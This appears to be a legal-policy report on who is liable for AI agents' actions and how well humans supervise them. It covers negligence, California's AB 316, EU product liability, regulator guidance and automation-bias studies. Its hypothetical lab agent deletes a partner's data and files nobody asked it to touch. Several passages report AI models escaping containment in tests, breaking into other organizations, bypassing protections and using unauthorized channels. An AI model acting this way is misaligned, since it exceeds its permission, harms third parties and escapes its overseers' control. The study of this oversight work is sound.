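The scientist's instructions are evidence of what the company intended. If she told the agent to pay no more than $500 a bottle, the company can show that the order departed from that intention. If she told it to buy whatever it needed, a court may see only a bad bargain. But a private instruction doesn't warn the supplier. A limit of $500 a bottle built into the ordering software would have protected the company better than arguing afterward about what she told the agent.

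A mistake could also benefit the drug company. Suppose the supplier's website lists the $400 bottle at $4, and the agent buys 50 of them. The supplier now wants to cancel the sale, so what the company knew becomes important. If the scientist first sees the price in her weekly summary, she learns of it too late to affect the orders already made. If she notices the mistake and lets the agent buy another 500, the supplier has a much better case for cancelling those. Reading the summary each week gives the company very little control over its contracts, but it can make the company answerable for what she learned.

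### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Agents owe their principals loyalty and can be sued for their own wrongs. A computer program can't agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty, and it has no money to pay damages. The Restatement of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, therefore treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

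If a purchasing clerk exceeds her authority, the contract binds her employer only if the employer gave the supplier reason to believe that she had the authority to make it. Nobody has fully worked out how to apply this rule to software. The American Act attributes an agent's order to the company but makes the order's effect depend on the circumstances, so a supplier who knew about the agent's spending limit might not be able to enforce an order above it.

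The law also treats harm caused by an employee differently from harm caused by an AI agent. If an employee carelessly deletes a partner's data at work, the employer generally has to pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised him perfectly. This is called vicarious liability, and it depends on the employee having done wrong. An AI agent can't commit a wrong in the legal sense, so the partner has to show that the company itself, or some person working for it, was at fault. Replacing an employee with software could therefore reduce what a company owes for the same accident. Courts could close this gap by judging the agent's conduct as if a person had done it, but that would change the law.

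### The deleted data: what reasonable care requires

The partner would probably look first at its contract with the drug company. If the company promised in that contract to keep the data safe, the partner may not need to prove carelessness. Some American courts would then allow only a contract claim if the loss was purely financial. To win a negligence claim, the partner would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

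A duty of care is usually easy to establish. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis *AB 316* (2025). A company that holds a partner's files and gives software access to them is unlikely to convince a court that it owed the partner no duty of care.

What counts as reasonable care is harder, and the best-known American case on it happens to concern an absent supervisor. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution (*B*) against the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).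 Failing to take the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

We can apply the same reasoning to the agent, using invented figures. If losing the data would cost the partner $500,000, and an agent with permission to delete it has a 1 percent chance of doing so in 90 days, the expected loss is $5,000.

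| Precaution | Cost | Would leaving it out be careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent read the files but not delete them | $200 | Yes |
| Keep a backup | $1,000 | Yes, if the agent can delete the files |
| Pay someone $50 an hour to watch day and night | $108,000 | No |

Courts rarely have figures like these, and juries don't do the calculation. But the ranking would stay the same even if the numbers changed a lot, and it suggests that courts deciding negligence cases will consider permissions and backups first and watching only later. If the data were worth $50 million, the expected loss would be $500,000, and constant watching might seem worth the cost. Even then, watching would add little if the company had already removed the agent's permission to delete.

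Arguing that the loss was unforeseeable probably won't help the company much. The partner needs to show only that this general kind of loss was foreseeable, not that anyone could have predicted the agent's exact steps. For example, it is foreseeable that software that can delete files may delete the wrong ones. More surprising conduct is also becoming foreseeable. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment during tests and broke into other organizations without anyone telling them to, so a company will now struggle to call such conduct unimaginable.

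The company's best defense against a complaint about the weekly summaries is that they didn't cause the loss. If the agent deleted everything in four seconds, that defense works, because daily summaries wouldn't have saved the data either. If it deleted the files in batches over ten days, a daily check could have saved most of them. The partner therefore has to match each complaint to how the loss happened. It can still complain about the permission to delete in either case.

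### When too little supervision is the fault

Supervision matters most once there has been a warning. Suppose the scientist reads in the week-three summary that the agent "removed duplicate files" from a shared folder, which nobody had asked it to do. She does nothing, and in week five the agent deletes the partner's data. She can no longer call the loss a surprise. A careful person would have paused the agent or taken away the permission, and a jury could find her company careless because she did neither. The Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* saw comparable evidence in McGee's 23 strikeouts.

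Not reading the summaries wouldn't protect the company either, because it can be negligent for not knowing what a careful person would have known. A company that sets up summaries and then ignores them may look worse than one that never set them up.

A supervisor who can't do anything useful adds little to the company's defense. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The scientist has the authority, but she gets her information up to a week late and has no time to stop a deletion that takes four seconds. Artzt and deVadoss would also attach legal duties to the decision to delegate, so that a company that lets an agent act without review has to define the agent's powers in advance. Ordinary negligence law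 can already cover much of this, because a court can find that the company was careless to give the agent too much power on day one, even if nobody could have done anything on day 35.

### California bars one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

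The statute does not make companies liable for everything their agents do. The partner still has to prove its case, and the defendant may offer any other defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

In the laboratory example, the drug company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to delete the data on its own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it, or that the developer had hidden a known fault. The first of these arguments is hard to separate from the forbidden one, because a good lawyer will present the agent's independence as evidence that its behavior was unforeseeable. Judges will have to decide how much of that reasoning to allow.

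Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls California's ban on this defense "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The ban probably mainly stops defendants from arguing that the agent acted independently and that its choice broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the harm. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a cruder version of that argument without needing a statute.

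### Europe's new product liability rules

Unlike negligence, which depends on how somebody behaved, product liability depends on whether a product was defective, so the maker can be liable even if it took every care. The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985, but it was never clear that they covered software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

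The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI systems count as software. The developer of an AI agent is therefore a manufacturer, though free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

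The directive also comes closest in this area to a legal definition of control, although the control it defines is the manufacturer's. A product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer supplies or modifies parts of it, including software updates, authorizes or consents to someone else doing so, or is able to supply updates. The manufacturer does not have to monitor the product or know where it is.

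A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use that defense if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. If the laboratory agent's developer replaced the underlying model on day 40 and the new model handled files unsafely, the developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the agent didn't have this defect on day one. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. Giving an agent a goal probably isn't a substantial modification, but retraining its model might be.

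The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers could greatly help claimants when an agent's mistake runs through thousands of steps.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm: death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so the partner gets nothing for its research files. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the overpriced reagents, and discrimination against job applicants doesn't trigger liability by itself. The directive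 could apply if the agent ordered the wrong chemical and an explosion injured a technician, or if a similar agent erased somebody's family photographs.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that sells the software is an agent of the company that uses it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and says he was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

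In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, the employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring, and its tools did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically. The ruling is compatible with the rule that software can't be a legal agent, because the agent here is Workday, a corporation. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

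If the theory holds, the developer of the laboratory agent could be liable to rejected applicants alongside the drug company. The applicants' case would be stronger if the agent had more independence, because a tool that only applied the employer's rules would look less like a delegate.

A company may also have to answer for what its software writes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that the search suggestions Google's software generated were Google's own content, but that Google generally had to act only once someone had told it that a suggestion violated their rights. Waiting for complaints may be reasonable for suggestions, which list words that people often search for together. It may be less reasonable for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, because they contain whole paragraphs that nobody wrote before.

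### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: who enters the website

Perplexity sells a browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected and won a preliminary injunction. The court reasoned that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to support this reasoning. Power Ventures had kept collecting data from Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held that the users' consent was no longer enough.

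On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court saw the user as the one who accesses the site, through the agent. The judges added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

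Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues. For now, a user's permission is probably enough under hacking law in the western states that the court covers, at least for an agent that works as Comet does. The ruling doesn't decide whether a customer who sends an agent breaks a website's terms of use.

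The decision is good for Perplexity but may be less good for people who use agents. If the user is the one who enters the website, she also looks like the obvious person to blame for what the agent does there. The same reasoning could be used against a drug company whose agent entered a partner's system, since the agent's developer could argue that it never accessed the system itself.

### Developer or deployer, fault or no fault

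The case for placing liability on developers is that they can fix a problem once for everyone. A developer sees failures across thousands of customers, while the drug company sees one deletion and can't inspect the model that caused it. Developers also write the contracts and can use them to shift losses onto customers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of models.

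The argument for holding deployers liable is that they choose the agent's task and permissions, and would have little reason to restrict its access if the developer bore every loss. The developer would also have to charge careful customers for accidents caused by careless ones, or sell an agent that can do very little.

Each argument is sound for a different kind of failure, and a court can divide responsibility when both companies were at fault. Cases where neither was at fault are harder. Suppose the developer tested the agent well and the drug company restricted and monitored it sensibly, but the agent still destroyed a stranger's data. The stranger would bear the loss under negligence, while strict liability would make the developer or the deployer pay without any proof of carelessness.

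Mukherjee and Chang want strict or no-fault schemes at the enterprise or sector level because they think tracing an accident to a particular human decision is often hopeless. Economists have a second argument for strict liability, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980. A negligence rule gives a company a reason to be careful each time it uses an agent, but no reason to use agents less, since a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway. Under strict liability the company pays for those accidents too, so it has a reason to count them as a cost of using the agent.

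Strict liability also faces serious objections. It could discourage people from using agents even where the agents are safer than the employees they replace, particularly if nobody holds human work to the same standard. A small business might not find insurance. Claimants would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, which may be the hardest thing for an outsider to show.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also decides how much meaningful human control matters in court. Under negligence, a company has to justify the limits it set and its supervision of the agent, and court decisions would over time establish a standard of reasonable oversight. Under strict liability, a company pays the same for a given accident whether its supervision was excellent or nonexistent, though better supervision should lead to fewer accidents.

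The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim, such as an organization that somebody else's agent breaks into, never dealt with either company. That victim had no chance to negotiate protection or restrict the agent's permissions, and it may not be able to find out what anyone did wrong. The drug company's partner, by contrast, chose to share its data and could have insisted on read-only access, a backup and a promise to pay for any damage, so there is less reason to give it more than its contract and the law of negligence provide.

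## What regulators have said about AI agents in particular

In 2026, regulators in several countries wrote about AI agents directly, whereas courts have had to apply rules written for employees, barges and stock-ordering computers. The regulators mostly agree that a company is responsible for what its agent does. Few have said how closely a person has to supervise the agent, and the most specific statements are in guidance rather than binding rules.

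### The British joint statement and the letter to ministers

Four British regulators oversee areas in which agents act for consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the ICO enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service, a case that could concern all four.

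The four regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), and on 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The statement explains how existing law applies to these agents, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* quotes the regulators as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

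This resembles California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but the British sentence is only the regulators' view of laws they already enforce. It also leaves open how much supervision is enough. Two travel companies might use the same booking agent, with one checking every refund refusal and the other checking none. Both are responsible if the agent misleads a customer, but neither can tell from that sentence whether its supervision beforehand was adequate.

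On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers about their work on personal agents and what they expect of firms launching them (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". According to KBY Technologies, they expect a firm to check before launch whether it needs authorization, and to guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

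The regulators also expect agents to leave users in control, with a clear understanding of the risks. This is a kind of control standard, but it concerns consumers using a product that somebody else built. The scientist in the laboratory example, by contrast, controls an agent for a company that has to answer for it. Even for consumers, "in control" could mean approving each purchase or just setting a monthly budget.

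KBY Technologies says the letter moves liability to the deployer. This seems overstated, since the same article says the letter announces no new rule, and deployers were already liable under the existing ones. Loosemore complains that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A mistaken benefit claim can matter far more than a mistaken purchase, and he doesn't want the rules for shopping to be applied to public services too.

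### The data regulator's enquiries and call for evidence

The ICO was already looking into AI agents a few weeks before the joint statement. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorized communication channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". As Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents*, the ICO has not found anybody in breach.

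On the same day, 8 October, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, lists the call's six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawfulness. He turns them into questions for a business, such as what the agent can access, and who is responsible for a mistake if one company made the tool and another set it up. Human control falls mainly under automated decisions, where the statutory definition of meaningful human involvement already applies. The ICO will use the responses in new guidance and in its statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which may eventually cover agents in more detail.

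In an earlier report on agentic AI, the ICO wrote that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" for handling data (quoted in JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*). The ICO also pointed out that organizations can control which actions an agent may take and which information it can reach, which weakens any claim by a company that it couldn't have controlled its agent. If the partner's data in the laboratory example included medical records, data protection law would cover their deletion, and the drug company could hardly say that the agent's permission to delete them was beyond its control.

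In the same report, the ICO wrote that "agentic systems must never take actions that break the law" (ICO's *Innovation opportunities*). This is a strict standard for results, but it doesn't specify how to supervise the systems. Nobody can guarantee that a system that chooses its own steps will meet it, so a company still has to work out which precautions are enough. The sentence comes from a discussion of innovations the ICO would like to see, so it probably describes a goal for designers more than a test for deployers.

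### A human "actively checking"

The CMA gives the most direct British instruction about supervision, in guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says that a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Negligence law, by contrast, does not treat software and employees alike. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

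The CMA tells businesses to have "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions, which, read literally, would mean approving each action. Its example of an agent that processes refunds is less demanding. Someone with appropriate experience should "regularly review" the agent's exchanges with customers and quickly correct its instructions if something is wrong, which puts that person on the loop at most.

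The example is probably the better guide to what the CMA wants, because regular reviews would add little if somebody had already approved every refund. If so, a shop that handles 3,000 refund requests a week could comply by reading a few hundred of them, though the CMA doesn't specify a number or an interval. It says quick action matters most when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

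Under the ICO's draft guidance, spot checks would not count as meaningful involvement, which matters when a decision significantly affects someone. Refusing a refund on a pair of shoes rarely has such an effect, but refusing credit usually does. A shop that used one agent for both decisions would therefore need two kinds of supervision, though it might describe either supervisor as "in the loop".

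In a separate policy paper, the CMA considers an agent that compares prices, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. Ashurst reports that the paper's suggested safeguards include accepting liability for the agent's actions and obtaining "mandatory confirmation".

The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Developers could come under financial regulation as their agents begin to arrange borrowing, make payments and take investment decisions, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice.

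If a developer needs the FCA's authorization, the FCA will examine the company before it can offer the service. This partly resembles the British scheme for self-driving cars, but the FCA authorizes firms to carry on certain activities and doesn't certify that a particular agent needs no supervision.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore has been more specific about when a person should step in. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before deployment, for instance by giving it only the tools and data its task requires, and to choose checkpoints at which the agent must wait for a person's approval.

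The suggested checkpoints include ones for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment, and behavior that is unusual for the agent. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as a maximum price. In the laboratory example, the advice would work roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Should it wait for approval? |
|---|---|
| Screens ten million molecules | No, unless it does something unusual, such as opening an unrelated database |
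| Orders reagents | Yes, at least above a sum that the company has chosen |
| Rejects job applicants | Yes, because the decisions matter a great deal to the applicants |
| Deletes the partner's data | Yes, because nobody can undo it without a backup |

This would have prevented the worst event of the run. The scientist would have received a single request to delete a partner's files, which she would presumably have refused. It would help less with the applicants, because 5,000 proposed rejections would produce 5,000 requests, and she could easily start approving them without reading them. The framework warns about such automation bias, and advises companies to make requests easy to understand and to regularly check whether their human oversight works.

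Singapore's guidance is fairly clear about where companies should put a human, but much less clear about what would make that person's approval meaningful. It doesn't specify how many requests a person can properly handle in a day, or what rate of refusals would suggest that she is paying attention.

### American standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST develops voluntary technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. It noted that agents can already work on their own for hours. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity, but it doesn't set a required level of human control.

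Work on identity could still make a long-running process easier to oversee while it runs. Suppose one of the laboratory agent's sub-agents requests access to a partner's database on day 60. Whoever is watching needs to know which agent made the request, who authorized it and whether that permission has expired. If every company records these things differently, the partner's software can't check them, and revoking the scientist's permission may not stop a sub-agent that has its own password. A common standard could fix both problems. The company or its regulator would still have to decide how often someone should check.

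### When a promise of control becomes a legal duty

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to claims about AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency has not announced a finding against either company, and these reports don't show that it is investigating claims about human supervision.

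The ban could still apply to such claims. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Suppose a company advertises that "a person reviews every payment" its agent makes, but according to its logs, one employee approved payments faster than anyone could read them. The FTC could argue that customers reasonably understood "reviews" to mean that somebody looked at the payments. It wouldn't have to decide how much human control the law requires, because it would be judging the company by its own advertisement.

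This gives companies a reason to describe their supervision accurately, but also to promise very little. If a company says plainly that nobody checks its agent's payments, it has deceived no one, and the FTC would have to show instead that the practice was unfair. That generally requires substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The test could reach some careless deployments, but it is closer to the cost-benefit reasoning of negligence law than to a rule about supervision.

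### Principles or a stated standard

Those who favor flexible principles argue that agents differ too much for a single number to suit them all. A weekly check may be enough for an agent that sorts meeting notes but far too infrequent for one that moves money. Any number a regulator chose would be wrong for most agents and would soon be out of date for the rest. The CMA does not favor sweeping new rules because it thinks they may be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. The DRCF similarly emphasizes in *The Future of Agentic AI* that regulation should enable innovation.

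A workable standard also cannot require a person to approve every step, because that would come close to prohibiting agents. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, a group of government officials, describes an agent in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) as a system for which a person sets the goal and the boundaries "rather than directing each step".

The counterargument is that a company can't comply with a standard nobody has stated. The law firm CMS writes in *AI shopping agents* that the answers to how British consumer law applies to these products are "uncertain and untested". A shop that reads 5 percent of its agent's conversations doesn't know whether the CMA would regard this as active checking, yet it could be fined a tenth of its turnover. A large company can ask its lawyers and absorb the risk, but a small one may supervise its agent far more than it needs to, avoid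 agents altogether, or use one without knowing whether it complies.

MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarizes an April DRCF blog post reporting that firms had asked for coordination between regulators and for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. The regulators said at the time that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control. Six months later they emphasized that existing law applies. These positions are compatible because a law can apply to agents without making clear what it requires of the people who run them.

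The critics' complaint is weak on responsibility, because the British regulators have been very clear about it. Neely sensibly concludes that companies should name someone accountable for every agent now, without waiting for answers to the hard cases. The complaint is much stronger on supervision. Companies have always had vague duties, such as reasonable care, but they could look to decades of court decisions about what careful people do, and there are hardly any such decisions about agents.

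Regulators could address much of this complaint without choosing a number. Singapore's checkpoints show that an official body can name the actions that should require a human decision and leave the rest to the company. The CMA's refund example would be far more useful if it included a volume of requests, a sample size and a verdict on whether that sample was enough. Such an example wouldn't bind a court, but a small shop could compare its own practice with it.

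## What studies show about people supervising automated systems and agents

A regulator would need to know how well people check an agent's work before it could say how many refund requests one person can properly check. A court would need the same evidence to decide whether a company really supervised its agent. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with pilots, plant operators and doctors, and since 2025 several groups have tested people who supervise current AI systems.

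Automation bias is one well-established problem. Another is loss of vigilance, in which people become less likely to notice a rare event the longer they watch for it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation also takes away the practice a person needs to step in when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, that overseeing them makes people worse at overseeing.

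### An experiment with radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

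Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 percent.

The AI system was imaginary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, praises the experiment's design but warns against applying its figures directly to medical practice. Probably no hospital would tolerate a system that is wrong three times in ten. The radiologists also never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap may be due to the correct suggestions helping them.

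Wrong suggestions may also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the share of cancers radiologists found fell from 71 percent to 39 percent when an AI system wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cases.

### Do the findings hold for current AI?

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with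 85 percent for the doctors who got error-free advice. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the faulty advice from lowering scores. The result is a reason for caution about laws that rely on training, including the EU AI Act, which calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine paid people online to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In a real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors' notes looked much the same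 with or without a chatbot's help. The doctors therefore don't seem to have copied its assessments, though this doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

The experiment closest to supervising an agent is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others, where a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a mistake that the check didn't catch. The researchers had told all the participants that the check covered only basic functions.

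Participants easily spotted the visible failures but missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners, but people with more experience with AI agents did no better than people with less.

These results suggest that a court should give little weight to a supervisor's testimony that she felt sure, because participants felt about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish good checking from bad either. The time spent on a task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code.

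The warning from a visible failure may also wear off quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty.

### How people supervise agents in practice

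Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the longest 0.1% of runs nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

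People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. (A turn is the agent's work between one human message and the next.)

Agents can now run far longer than that. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, February 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked for about 25 hours without interruption. People also run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on a day in June, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 agent-hours a day. If one of those employees worked an eight-hour day, she would have nearly nine hours of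 agent work to supervise for every hour she worked. Use outside OpenAI was considerably lighter.

### Why approving less can still mean control

The rise in automatic approval may reflect a change in how users supervise agents rather than less supervision. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user may let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the laboratory example, the scientist would have less control if she approved 300 reagent orders without reading them than if she let the agent order without her approval but watched the prices and stopped it at the first strange one.

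A later experiment suggests that human approval often does little to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

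Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and people might well look harder at commands that could destroy their own work. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is bad news for any company that plans to send one employee thousands of approval requests.

The usage data can't show whether people interrupt at the right moments, because Anthropic didn't count the times they should have interrupted but didn't. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). Few of the listed reasons seem to be about preventing harm. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption, and The Decoder interprets the same figures as showing that these users grant more freedom without intervening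 much more often.

People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Most of what we know about them comes from programming, where results are unusually easy to test. Anthropic's model Claude did much of the classifying. Anthropic acknowledged, when it let outside researchers study its data, that mistakes in such classifications are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

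The biggest gap in these studies is agents that run unattended. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. However, the study covers only sessions in which a person and the agent took turns. It excludes non-interactive use, which was a substantial share of activity and is much closer to a 90-day laboratory run.

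### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a law requiring people to supervise an automated system may do harm if they often can't catch its mistakes. The 41 policies he reviewed assume that a person will correct the algorithm's errors, but the evidence shows that people mostly can't do this reliably. Having a person supervise the algorithm still reassures officials and the public, so a government can adopt one that it might otherwise have had to reject.

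Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The public could then review the decision.

Weak oversight may still be better than none, since the participants who supervised the coding agent caught 28 of the 71 silent defects. A very strict demand for evidence could also keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Even so, oversight should still be tested. A company could plant known errors in its agent's work and count how many its supervisors find, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. If the supervisors found 14 percent, the company could hardly tell a court that their review made the agent safe.

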